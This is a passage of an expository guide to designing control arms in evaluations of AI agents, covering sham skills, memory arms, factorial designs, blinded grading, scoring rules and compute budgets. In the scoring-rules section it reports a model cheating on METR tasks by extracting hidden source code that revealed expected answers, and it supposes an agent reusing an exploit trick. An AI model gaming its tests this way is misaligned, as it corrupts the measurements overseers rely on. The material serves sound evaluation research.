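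*SkillCenter* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a large skill library. Skills found by keyword search never beat three irrelevant skills of matched length. Supplying the right skill directly made a decisive difference only when the model lacked the knowledge in that skill.

A sham can also do harm. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) studied agents that work from a short digest of earlier events. When the experimenters replaced some of the digest with invented facts of the same format and length, the agents made 18% more retrievals than agents with no digest, apparently to check information that didn't fit. A real digest would look better than it is when compared with that sham, so an experiment with a sham also needs the plain baseline.

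Experimenters can make narrower sham controls by replacing one part of a skill at a time. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) changed the names of skills in one arm and their instructions in another. Renaming a skill mostly preserved its effect, while putting different instructions under the old name eliminated the largest gains.

Giving an agent wrong instructions tests something different from giving it irrelevant ones. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), an agent completed 23% of 30 tasks with no skills, 40% with useful skills, and 20% with harmful skills meant for the same situations. The 20-point gap between useful and harmful skills shows that the agent responded to the skills' content. Reporting that gap as the benefit of skills would be misleading, because useful skills raised success by 17 points over no skills.

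### Cheap alternatives and equal effort

*Rethinking AI Hardware* (Chen, 2026) lacks a low-compute alternative as a control arm. It simulated an agent with a large cloud model for planning, a small on-device model for reasoning, and fixed rules for reflexes. The average task took 523 milliseconds, 75.6% less than the 2,146 milliseconds it took when every task went to the cloud. Chen attributes the efficiency mainly to dividing up the cognitive work. The only other baseline sent every task to the small model, which took 179 milliseconds but couldn't be expected to handle the hard tasks well.

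A simpler design would have only two layers. It could send the same 22.4% of tasks to the cloud and the rest to the small model. Chen's averages suggest that this would take about

0.224 × 2,146 + 0.776 × 179 ≈ 620 milliseconds,

a reduction of 71%. Most of the saving in time therefore seems to come from keeping easy tasks off the cloud, which doesn't require three layers. The reflex layer looks more valuable for energy, where the same arithmetic gives a saving of 58% for two layers, compared with Chen's 71% for three. All of these figures depend on the delays and energy costs that Chen assumed for the simulation, but a two-way arm would have cost almost nothing to add.

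Unequal tuning is harder to see in a finished paper. Suppose the developer in the invented example tried ten versions of the note-writing instruction, ran each on the 200 tasks, and reported the best. Even if all ten were equally good, some of the reported version's lead over the baseline would be luck. If the agent had about a 50% chance of passing each task, the standard deviation of a score would be √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 points. The best of ten equal versions would on average score 1.54 standard deviations above their true level, or 5.4 points, which is most of the 8-point gain in the example. This inflation would be smaller if the agent nearly always passed some tasks and nearly always failed others.

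To remove the bias, the developer can also try ten versions of the baseline's prompt, choose the best prompt for each agent on a separate set of tasks, and then run only those two on the 200. The baseline then also benefits from any real improvements the developer finds along the way, such as a clearer statement of the goal.

### Memory in three arms

A memory can preserve what happened in earlier attempts, or it can preserve conclusions about what happened. Three arms separate these functions. One agent has no memory. Another can read the raw record of earlier attempts, meaning the full transcripts of observations, actions and results. A third gets distilled lessons, which are short notes that a model has written from those same transcripts. Call their pass rates N, R and D. Then

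D − N = (R − N) + (D − R).

R − N is the effect of giving the agent its past experience in unprocessed form, including any harm from the longer prompt. D − R is the effect of turning that experience into lessons. A developer who compares only D with N and finds a gain can't separate these two effects. If R is as high as D, the lessons add no benefit over the raw record, though they may still take fewer tokens to read. If R is below N, the transcripts are probably too long or messy to use, and the memory is worthwhile only because it was distilled.

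Both memory arms must draw on the same earlier attempts, or D − R will also reflect differences in experience. Jarmak describes an arrangement that makes this easy, in which one program adds each attempt to a record that nobody edits, and a second program reads the record and writes the lessons to a separate store. If the developer later changes the format of the lessons, the second program can rebuild them all from the record. An agent that overwrites its record with summaries can't rebuild its lessons this way, because it has lost whatever the summaries omitted.

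D − R still mixes two changes, since lessons are shorter than transcripts and also more interpreted. An arm with raw excerpts cut to the length of the lessons would help separate them. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) isolates another factor, knowing which attempts succeeded, by giving the model that writes the skills the same attempts with and without success and failure labels. A sham arm for the lessons is also worthwhile, because Zhao and colleagues found one system in which corrupting the lessons made little difference.

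Memory also creates a problem that other attributes don't: an attempt can change the agent that makes the next one. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated attempts at a task aren't independent if the second can read what the first learned. In its memory-off condition, every attempt gets a new session and working directory, attempts don't share history or cache folders, and nothing an attempt produces goes into a later one. For the memory arms, the simplest approach is to build the store from a separate set of tasks, freeze it, and give every attempt an identical copy. This measures the value of an existing memory. To measure how quickly an agent learns on the job, an experimenter has to let the store grow and should treat the whole sequence of tasks as one observation.

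### The attention-schema experiments

The equal-size arm is important when an attribute adds trained parts to a neural network, as a series of experiments on attention schemas shows. Attention in a neural network gives some parts of the input more influence than others, and an attention schema is an agent's simplified model of its own attention. According to Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain uses such a model to control its attention and to understand what other people are attending to.

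Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained an agent to catch a falling ball with a paddle on a small grid. Random black pixels covered the grid except inside a movable window, which represented the agent's attention. One version also received a map of the window's position, which served as its attention schema. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (Piefke, Doerig and colleagues, 2024) says that the map was essential for learning to control the window. But Wilterson and Graziano had built the map into the agent, which gave it information that the baseline had to work out from a noisy picture, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent would develop a schema by itself.

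*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to groups of agents and compared five ways of arranging an attention module and a recurrent network. One arrangement had attention alone. Three had both modules, with the recurrent network before, after or alongside attention. In the fifth, the recurrent network learned to predict attention's output and could switch parts of attention off, which made it an attention schema.

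Liu and colleagues compared the schema with several alternatives, three of which also had a recurrent network. This is a better test than comparing the schema with attention alone, although the schema still needed some extra layers of its own. The agents played two cooperative games, escaping from ghosts and cleaning a maze. The schema did best, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantages "marginal".

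Piefke and colleagues went back to the falling ball in early 2024, replicating the 2021 result with a different learning algorithm and testing whether a schema could emerge by itself. In place of the built-in map, their agent had a black square on a separate grid, which it could move however it liked. The agent earned 2 points for a catch and lost 2 for a miss, so the average scores convert directly into the share of balls caught:

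| Agent, with half the pixels outside the window black | Balls caught |
|---|---|
| Learned to use the square | 93% |
| Built-in map of the window | 94% |
| Learned to use the square, which then moved at random | 49% |
| Learned to use the square, which the experimenters then removed | 28% |
| Trained without the square | 29% |

Moving the square at random works as a sham control. The agent still receives a square but loses the information in its movements, and catches fall from 93% to 49%. Removing the square reduces them further, to 28%, probably because the agent had never had to do without that input. Piefke and colleagues consider randomising the better control for this reason. They also found that the square gave hints about the window's location rather than copying it. A separate network located the window correctly 60% of the time from the picture alone and 81% from the picture and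 the square together.

The square's usefulness depended on the noise. When every pixel outside the window was black, the window stood out and randomising the square did little harm. The main weakness is that Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent for each noise level, so their narrow error margins describe how one agent varies over 2,000 trials. Another agent with a different random start might have learned something else.

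Farrell, Ziman and Graziano tested whether an attention schema helps networks read each other's attention (*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, November 2024). They adapted Liu and colleagues' design and trained networks to sort pictures, such as golf balls from garbage trucks. They recorded the attention values of one network, the sender, and scrambled half of the records. A second network, the receiver, then learned to tell the real records from the scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

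| | Receiver without schema | Receiver with schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender without schema** | 52.8% | 54.6% |
| **Sender with schema** | 70.6% | 80.9% |

Having a schema made a network's attention much easier for others to recognise, and improved the network's own ability to recognise the attention of others somewhat less.

The networks with a schema had additional parts, so Farrell and colleagues needed to rule out extra complexity as the cause. They reasoned that if extra complexity improved learning in general, it should also help the networks sort pictures. The schema made no significant difference to the original sorting task (p = 0.73). In a second experiment, the networks learned a new pair of picture categories after the first, in the same way that the receivers had learned to judge attention. Again the schema made no significant difference (p = 0.46).

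This evidence is weak. Farrell and colleagues calculated that the two comparisons had statistical power of 6% and 11%, so they would very probably have missed an effect of the size observed. Extra capacity might also help with attention records even if it does not help with pictures. The training objective for the schema networks gave a weight of 0.95 to sorting pictures and 0.05 to predicting the network's own attention. A direct test would add a control arm of equal size by setting the second weight to zero, which would keep every part of the network but remove the training that produces the schema.

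The same arm would test a more mundane explanation for the sender's effect. The added parts set some attention scores to zero, and the records from schema networks include those zeros. A pattern of zeros may be easier to tell from its scrambled copy, whether or not the network has learned to predict the pattern.

In the third experiment, two networks coloured a picture together. They earned a joint reward for covering new pixels and lost some of it when they chose the same ones. The average reward was 1.76 when neither network had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 2.04 when both did. Across the experiments, gains appeared in judging attention, having one's attention judged and joint colouring, but none were detected in sorting pictures. The complexity check covered only pictures, so it provides little evidence about the colouring game. Farrell and colleagues have published their code and data,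 so anyone who repeats the work could easily add the zero-weight arm.

### When two parts interact

In Farrell and colleagues' first experiment, the receiver's schema added 1.8 points with an ordinary sender and 10.3 points with a sender that had a schema. The two schemas *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. A single number for the effect of the receiver's schema would be wrong for both kinds of sender.

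An invented example, separate from the 200-task one, makes the consequences plain. An agent can have a memory, a summariser that shortens long text, both or neither:

| | No summariser | Summariser |
|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | 50% | 52% |
| **Memory** | 50% | 64% |

Perhaps the notes in memory are too long to be useful until the summariser shortens them. A developer who adds memory to the bare agent gains 50 − 50 = 0 points and concludes that memory is useless. Another developer removes memory from the full agent, loses 64 − 52 = 12 points and concludes that it is essential. Both have measured correctly. The size of the interaction is the difference between their results:

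(64 − 52) − (50 − 50) = 12 points.

The drops in score from removing each part can't be added up as if they were shares of the total gain. Removing memory from the full agent lowers the score by 12 points and removing the summariser lowers it by 14, for a sum of 26, but the two parts together raised the score by only 14. Averaging each part's effect with and without the other gives 6 points for memory and 8 for the summariser. These averages add up to 14, but no agent in the table gains 6 points from memory, which adds nothing without the summariser and 12 points with it.

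In SkillsBench, the gain from adding skills may depend on the harness. Li and colleagues ran three models both in their makers' harnesses and in OpenHands, an open-source one. Skills added 18.2 points to Claude Opus 4.7's score in its maker's harness and 11.1 in OpenHands. The gains were 24.8 and 19.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 19.7 and 15.8 for GPT-5.5. These differences are modest for groups of 261 runs, but all three models gained more in their makers' harnesses. A company that tested skills in a maker's harness and deployed them in OpenHands could therefore get a smaller gain than it measured.

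### When a factorial design is worth its cost

A *factorial design* tests every combination of the parts under study, so two parts need four arms and five parts need 32. It uses runs efficiently because every run contributes to the estimate of every part's average effect. With equal numbers of independent runs in the four arms of a two-by-two design, however, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of an average effect. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size.

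Dong and colleagues' design shows how quickly the number of runs grows when factors are crossed. It crosses three levels of access to skills with memory on or off, four harnesses and 11 models. With four tasks and three repeats, this comes to 3,168 runs. Crossing skills with memory makes sense because both bring instructions into a fresh session and either might make the other unnecessary. The evaluation is still in progress, and with only four tasks so far, the design can provide detailed evidence about these interactions for a few scientific analyses but little about other work.

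Huang used a smaller factorial design to check whether a skill had shown no effect because a helpful section and a harmful one cancelled out. Huang kept the core instructions fixed and added worked examples, reference notes, both or neither. Pass rates for these four versions and the arm without a skill were all between 67.3% and 68.5%, so there was no sign of sections cancelling out.

To decide whether to keep the memory in an existing agent, a developer only needs to run that agent with and without memory. A factorial design, which tests all four combinations of memory and a second component, is worth the extra runs when the claim is about memory in agents generally, or when one component provides input to the other or could replace it.

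When an agent has many parts, the developer can start by testing only the bare agent, the full agent, each part added alone to the bare agent, and each part removed alone from the full agent. For five parts, this takes 12 arms instead of the 32 needed to test every combination. If adding a part doesn't change the score but removing it lowers the score by 12 points, the developer can then run the combinations that involve that part. This approach can miss interactions that cancel each other out, but it would detect the one between the memory and the summariser in the example.

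## Matching the tasks and the measurements

Control arms are useful only if the attribute can affect performance on the tasks. If an agent can finish every task without recalling anything, it will score the same with an excellent memory as with a useless one. A good task set therefore includes tasks that need the attribute and similar tasks that don't, and the experimenter writes down the expected result for each kind before the first attempt.

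### Tasks that need the attribute and tasks that don't

A task needs a memory if the agent can't do it properly without a fact from an earlier session. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) contains 600 such tasks. In one, a simulated user mentions that they go to Blue Bottle, a café, when they are out early enough. In a later request, the user says they are out early and want a small latte, but doesn't name a café.

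Rathi and colleagues kept a task only if an agent succeeded twice with the relevant old messages and failed twice without them, using the same tools and starting records. They work for Mem0, which sells memory software, but the check is a good one whoever runs it. It can still let through tasks that an agent can solve by guessing. If an agent guesses the answer with probability q, the task passes the two runs without history with probability (1 − q)². For q = 0.3 this is 0.49, so about half of such tasks would stay in the set.

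The fact also has to be out of the agent's view. For agents that learn by trial and error, *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) says that a task tests long-term memory only when ξ > K, where ξ is the number of steps between an event and the moment the agent needs it, and K is the number of steps the agent can take in at once. Many current language models can read a whole history in one prompt, so *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) recommends comparing the memory agent with one that has all the evidence in its prompt.

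The easiest way to make a matching task that doesn't need memory is to state the fact the agent would otherwise have to remember, as in "order a small latte from Blue Bottle." *PERMA* (2026), a test of how agents learn a user's preferences, uses a different control, placing some tasks at the start of the simulated timeline, before any relevant event has happened.

Suppose that the 200 tasks in the invented example had been 100 pairs of this sort. Here are two possible results, both with the same totals as before:

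| Tasks passed | Baseline | With memory, result A | With memory, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks that need an earlier fact | 24 | 40 | 32 |
| 100 tasks that state the fact | 78 | 78 | 86 |
| All 200 | 102 | 118 | 118 |

In result A, the agent gains 16 points on the tasks that need an earlier fact and nothing on the others. In result B, it gains 8 points on both kinds of task. A note about the café can't help when the request already names it, so result B suggests a general advantage, such as more computation or a prompt that repeats the goal. The number to report is the difference between the two gains, which is 16 points in A and 0 in B.

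This depends on what the memory is supposed to do. If the store also holds general lessons, such as "check the basket before paying", the developer should expect some gain on both kinds of task. Without a written prediction, the developer could easily call either result a success.

Psychologists have the same problem when they compare groups of people. *Windows to the soul* explains that patients with schizophrenia do worse than healthy people on almost every task, so a low score on a test of one ability is weak evidence of a deficit in that ability in particular. Farrell and colleagues used similar reasoning when they tested whether an attention schema made agents better at judging attention but not at sorting pictures.

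*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) used this design to compare, for each of 60 stored memories, the gain on tasks whose answer the memory contained with the gain on matched control tasks. The first gain was larger by an average of 0.33 in reward (95% interval 0.21 to 0.46). The selected tasks were the hardest in the set without the memory and the easiest with it. The paper notes that these tasks were chosen because the memory contained their answers, so the result mainly shows that the method can detect an expected effect.

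### Room for a difference

A task set can fail to show a difference between the agents because the tasks are too easy. If the baseline had passed 99 of the 100 tasks that state the fact, the agent with memory could have passed only one more, so a gain of zero would be poor evidence against a general advantage.

He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, measured how much room some memory benchmarks leave. They compared eleven memory systems with plain retrieval of passages from the raw conversation. They also gave the model no history at all, or only the passages that hold the answer. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of their three models:

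| Benchmark | No history | Plain retrieval | Only the right passages | Room above retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S | 17.6% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 2.8 points |
| PersonaMem-v2 | 28.5% | 48.4% | 69.7% | 21.3 points |

Even a perfect memory could hardly beat plain retrieval on LongMemEval-S. PersonaMem-v2 left plenty of room to improve on retrieval, but with this model none of the eleven systems beat it there either. The easiness of LongMemEval-S therefore doesn't fully explain why the systems failed to beat retrieval.

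Tasks that are too hard also hide differences, because both arms fail nearly everything. They can create false differences as well. *The assessment of executive function abilities in healthy and neurodegenerative aging* warns that people may do badly on a hard test because they don't understand it. An agent might fail a memory task because it can't produce the required output format. If one arm's notes happen to include an example of the format, that arm would look as if it remembered better.

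The two kinds of task should be similarly sensitive, or the attribute may seem to help one kind more only because that kind detects differences better. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* checked this for a verbal and a spatial memory test by computing each test's discriminating power, which is the variance of people's scores multiplied by the test's reliability. The values were 33.36 for the verbal test and 49.25 for the spatial test. The paper treats the tests as equally sensitive because the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence for that seems weak, since the second value is nearly 50% larger than the first and the sample was small.

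The practical way to choose tasks for agents is to run the baseline on candidate tasks in a pilot and keep those it passes some of the time. The pilot attempts shouldn't count towards the result, because the baseline failed some of the tasks only through bad luck and will do better on them next time.

Experimenters can also vary the difficulty deliberately. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a "memory length" test, in which an agent sees a single cue at the start of a corridor 1 to 100 steps long and has to act on it at the end. Two agents without a working memory learned nothing at any length above 1. Running both arms at every length can show the length at which memory starts to matter and the length at which it fails.

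### Testing one faculty at a time

In *Psychlab*, Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) tried to build such tests for a range of abilities. At DeepMind, where they worked, agents were learning to navigate 3D game worlds and play laser tag. Success in such a game doesn't show which abilities account for it, because the game draws on several and often allows more than one strategy. Psychologists have dealt with this problem by designing laboratory tasks that isolate one faculty at a time, and Leibo and colleagues built a laboratory for such tasks inside the game world. People and agents take the same tests. The player stands in front of a simulated screen and answers by looking at a target, and people steer the gaze with a mouse. In one of the eight tasks, some objects disappear and come back after a delay, and the player has to say whether any of them changed.

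Psychlab adjusts the difficulty to the agent. An agent moves up a level if it scores at least 75% on trials from the next level, and moves down if it scores below 50% at its own level. This produces a threshold, such as the size of the smallest shapes the agent can tell apart, and avoids most floor and ceiling effects. The experimenter has to compare the two arms by their thresholds, because they will see different trials and their pass rates would look similar even if one arm were much better.

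The case study was an agent called UNREAL, which had worse visual acuity than people at the same image resolution and learned more quickly about large targets than small ones. Leibo and colleagues then gave it a simple model of the fovea, the sharp centre of human vision. Its scores rose on the Psychlab tasks and on laser-tag tasks that the researchers hadn't designed. This is good evidence that the weakness measured by the narrow test was real.

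The test can still differ for people and agents when the protocol is the same. An experimenter can explain a task to a person, who then does it for an hour, whereas UNREAL had to work out the task from rewards over a long training period. Leibo and colleagues compare this to experiments with monkeys, where months of training may produce slowly formed habits that play no part in the human version.

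Language models can read instructions, but they keep nothing between requests, which is a problem for tests that rely on memory. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gave them tests that clinicians use on people. Two of these, the spatial working memory test and a card-sorting test, require a person to remember earlier moves, so the experimenters put all the model's past moves in the prompt. The paper acknowledges that this removes the memory component but argues that the other demands remain. A good score on this version of the "working memory" test would therefore be little evidence that a model can remember.

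*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what was being measured, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas, such as harmlessness. In 21% of the benchmarks, the model had to produce a specific output format, which can itself be difficult. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate. Bean and colleagues recommend testing side skills like formatting separately, which would catch the problem of the helpful example in the notes.

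There is less agreement about how to prove that a test is valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for predicting how an ability will relate to others, then checking whether the scores match. The prediction for the two kinds of memory task is a very small example. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) warns against borrowing the statistical models that psychologists use to infer abilities from human test scores. Those statistical models ignore how scale affects language models' scores, and the paper found that they fit badly and predicted new benchmarks less well.

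### What counts as the same task

The task is the same in both arms only if the starting state, tools, permissions, limits and scoring are the same. Jarmak describes one of her own designs that broke this rule. The tasks involved repositories, which hold a software project's files and their history. The system saw a transformed version of each repository in one arm and the original in the other. The matching task names made the fault easy to miss, but an adversarial review of the design found it, and Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid. Subtracting one arm's score from the other's on each task normally removes differences in difficulty, but here the two scores would have come from different problems.

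The repository's version, the installed software and the scoring code are all part of the task in this sense. Before every attempt, an experimenter can compute a checksum, a short code derived from the files, and confirm that it matches across the arms. A memory arm has to differ in having a store. But if the developer provides the store by letting the agent write files anywhere, the agent also gains a scratchpad, so the baseline needs the same permission.

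Even when both arms run identical tasks, the attribute may be relevant to very few of them. For memory and retrieval, Jarmak addresses this with a *coverage-matched subset*, which contains only the tasks for which the system had an opportunity to return relevant material. The main comparison is between the two arms' scores on this subset. In result A of the invented example, suppose that the store held a relevant note for only 40 of the 200 tasks and that the whole gain came from those. The memory then added 40 points on those tasks (16/40) and 8 points overall (16/200). Jarmak reports the full set separately, because users also care how often the system has anything relevant.

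An agent may not use the added attribute even when it has the opportunity. On one candidate task in Jarmak's benchmark, the agent ran for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. She removed the task from the comparison because both arms had in effect received the same treatment. This is safer than discarding single attempts in which the agent ignored its notes, because the whole task is removed from both arms. She also insists on declaring the exclusion rule before anyone sees the outcomes. Applying the rule only to pilot runs is safer still.

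Task selection and rules about tool use can decide the result of a comparison. Jarmak's team ran two studies of whether a retrieval tool helps an agent. The agent with the tool did slightly better than the plain baseline in one study and worse in the other. The studies selected their tasks differently and had different rules for making agents use the tool.

### Carry-over and the order of tasks

When an agent keeps its memory from one task to the next, the order of the tasks becomes part of the treatment. In the invented pairs, an agent that first gets the request naming Blue Bottle can write the name down and use it when the other version comes up. Giving each attempt its own frozen copy of the memory store prevents this.

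Memory carried over between episodes can also hurt performance. *MemBodied* (2026) describes a robot-control model that normally clears its memory at the start of each episode. When the experimenters left the memory in place, average success on five tasks fell from 50.0% to 36.8%. Success on Put Back Block fell from 40% to 18%, perhaps because the robot was relying on the block's position in the previous episode. Success on one task rose from 22% to 28%. The model had trained only with cleared memory, so an agent trained with continuous memory might do better.

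Keeping earlier work helped the research agents in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), mostly when they had little time or computation for each task. With more time or computation, agents that started from scratch partly caught up. Some agents that kept their work applied a lesson from earlier work too broadly and stopped looking for approaches that would have suited the new task.

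An experimenter who wants to study accumulation needs to plan the order of the tasks. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) ran memory agents through 500 software tasks in one fixed order. That order put the useful source first in 55 of the 66 pairs of related tasks identified beforehand. The next priority was to put a task before others that looked similar but that it shouldn't help with. This gives a memory chances both to help and to mislead. Every arm had the same order, which is fair, but another order might produce a different gain.

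*Déjà View* (2026), a study of visual memory, used forty rotations of its trials so that no trial was always early or always late. With four tasks, the rotations would be ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. With memory carried over, scores changed by between −0.08 and +0.50 percentage points from the first ten positions to the last ten, so carry-over hardly mattered there. Rotation works less well when doing one task improves performance on another. B follows A directly in three of the four orders, so any benefit to B from doing A first stays in the average. A few random orders, used in every arm, would reduce this problem.

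### Graders who don't know the arm

A fixed program can check whether an order went to the right café, but someone has to judge whether an email conveys a decision. A judge who knows which agent wrote the email may favor the new version.

The best evidence for blinding graders comes from medicine. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect on subjective yes-or-no outcomes. The ratio of odds ratios, where 1 means no bias, was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). When reviewers pooled objective and subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01. *The impact of blinding on trial results* also concludes that unblinded assessors probably overstate benefits, with moderate certainty for the most direct comparisons. So blinding matters most when the grader has to use judgement.

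Language models now do much of this grading, and labels sway them too. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate sets of story requirements that models had chosen. The judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own choice and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had chosen them. Without labels, the judges didn't favour their own. A label such as "agent with memory" may also bias the scores.

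A grader can distort the comparison even without knowing the arm. Suppose that it accepts correct work with probability s and wrong work with probability f. An arm whose true pass rate is p gets an observed rate of s × p + f × (1 − p), so

observed difference = (s − f) × true difference.

Rathi and colleagues cite an audit in which one automated judge accepted about 63% of answers that were deliberately wrong but on topic. If a judge accepted every right answer and 63% of all wrong ones, a true gain of 8 points would appear as about 3. The problem is worse if the judge accepts wrong answers at different rates in the two arms. Suppose both arms truly pass half their tasks, but the judge accepts 15% of one arm's wrong answers and 10% of the other's because the first arm writes with more confidence. The first arm would then seem 2.5 points better.

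Before grading, the experimenter should therefore mix the two arms' work together and remove notes, file names and phrases such as "as you told me last week". Some clues will remain. The experimenter can check how well the arms were hidden by asking graders to guess the arm, and can estimate f for each arm by having them grade a set of answers with known errors.

### Measuring the steps as well as the result

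A final score doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. The system may have failed to store a fact, failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it and not used it. He et al. traced a sample of facts from the original conversations into each system's store. MemoryOS, one of the eleven systems, kept 98.4% of them without loss. It still scored 7.6 to 10.0 points below plain retrieval on LongMemEval-S, depending on the model, so its main problem probably came after storage. Memory-R2 kept only 72.6% intact, so its developers would do better to look at how it writes notes.

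Some step measures apply to only one arm, since a baseline without a store can't retrieve anything. Others, such as the number of times an agent repeats a failed action, apply to both. The experimenter should name one main outcome before starting, because with ten measures, at least one will quite likely favour the new version by chance.

### Scoring rules fixed in advance

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR worked out the horizon under three rules:

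| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR's standard method counts the attempts as failures, so 11.3 hours is the only one of the three figures that nobody could have picked to suit the result. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out isn't a neutral compromise, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

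The rule can even change which arm wins. Suppose 20 of the 118 passes in the invented memory arm came from exploiting the test, perhaps because the agent had noted a trick that worked and reused it, and only 2 of the baseline's 102 did. If the rule excludes those passes, the baseline wins 100 to 98.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | With memory | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 118 of 200 (59.0%) | 102 of 200 (51.0%) | +8.0 points |
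| Leave out | 98 of 180 (54.4%) | 100 of 198 (50.5%) | +3.9 points |
| Count as failures | 98 of 200 (49.0%) | 100 of 200 (50.0%) | −1.0 points |

The middle row also compares different sets of tasks, since the arms lose different attempts. Before the first attempt, the developer has to write down the chosen rule and a definition of cheating that covers borderline cases. The people who apply that definition should not know which arm an attempt came from.

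## Setting resource limits and ending each attempt

Two arms can have identical tasks and scoring but use very different amounts of computation. In the invented example, the agent with memory uses an average of 150,000 tokens per attempt and the baseline uses 100,000, so some of the memory agent's 16 extra passes may come from the extra computation.

### What a budget can limit

A *budget* is the most that an attempt may use of some resource. An experimenter can limit at least six resources, and equalising one often leaves another unequal:

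| Budget | What it limits | What can still differ between the arms |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | text the model reads and writes | the price, if one arm writes more of its share |
| Model calls | requests to the model | the length of each request and reply |
| Tool calls | searches, commands and other actions | how much the model reasons between actions |
| Clock time | time from start to end | tokens, if one arm runs several calls at once |
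| Money | the bill | tokens, if the arms use models with different prices |
| Processor and RAM | the machine that runs the agent's programs | everything the model itself uses |

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, write the price of an attempt as

price = α₁ × n_I + α₂ × n_O,

where n_I is the number of input tokens (which the model reads), n_O is the number of output tokens (which it writes), and α₁ and α₂ are their prices. For Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, list $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the memory agent's extra 50,000 tokens would cost $0.20 if it read them all and $1.00 if it wrote them all.

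Cheaper tokens don't guarantee a cheaper attempt either. In Yang and colleagues' tests, output tokens from another model, GLM-5, cost less than a sixth as much as Opus 5.5's, but the average competition maths problem cost $0.175 with GLM-5 and $0.103 with Opus.

Limits on turns have a similar problem. The agent in *ParaAgent* (2026) takes about two actions per turn, while the agents it competes with take at most 1.1. An equal limit on turns would therefore give it nearly twice as many actions.

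The agent without the attribute can also cost more to run. *Think or Remember* (2026) compared an agent that kept its earlier reasoning in the prompt with one that dropped it. In one set of simulated science tasks, each agent got a full score in 7 of 52 cases, but the one that dropped its reasoning cost 2.24 times as much (95% interval 1.77 to 2.70). In one recorded pair of runs, the agent without its earlier reasoning wrote its plan out again.

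Building a memory also uses tokens. *The RSI Tax* (2026), a study of agents that learn from a stream of tasks, includes in the learning agent's total every token it uses to re-run finished tasks. If a frozen memory store took 4 million tokens to build, that would add 20,000 tokens per attempt over 200 attempts, or 2,000 per attempt over 2,000 attempts. The invented agent writes its notes as it works, so its 150,000 tokens already include the tokens used to build its memory.

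### Equal caps, equal spending and curves

An *equal cap* gives both versions of the agent the same maximum and lets either stop earlier. It shows which version does better under that limit, which is what a company needs to know if it caps spending at $2 per job.

Giving both arms the same cap doesn't make them spend the same amount. Yang and colleagues capped two methods at four times the output tokens allowed for a single answer, and they describe such caps as maximum allowances rather than matched costs. On 60 maths problems, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 46 right by answering once, at $0.051 per problem. It got 52 right by writing three answers and choosing one, at $0.176 per problem, and 48 right by criticising and revising its answer, at $0.096. Choosing did better than revising under the same cap, but it cost 83% more.

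An agent may use few tokens because it stops too early. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a study of agents that operate apps through the screen, one baseline often stopped on a wrong path with high confidence, well before its step limit. This lowered its token count without improving its success rate.

*Equal actual spending* compares the arms when they use the same amount of resources on average. It shows whether the attribute is a better use of those resources than whatever else the baseline could do with them. The experimenter therefore has to give the baseline something useful to do with the extra tokens, such as checking its work or making several attempts and choosing among them. Otherwise, the attribute will look better than it is. The baseline can't use the hidden grader to choose an attempt, because a real user wouldn't have one.

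A *curve of score against budget* for each arm shows the budgets at which the attribute is worth having. The two curves may cross. For example, a memory might lower the score at 50,000 tokens, because reading notes leaves too few tokens for the task, but raise it at 200,000.

A full curve needs runs at several budgets, but an experimenter can approximate it with runs at a single generous cap. They can log how many tokens each attempt had used when the agent submitted its work, then calculate how many attempts would have passed under any lower cap. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* similarly recorded whether an agent had made more than twice the reference number of tool calls, but never cut the agent off for it. The approximation doesn't work if the agent can see its remaining budget, because the agent may behave differently when it has less left.

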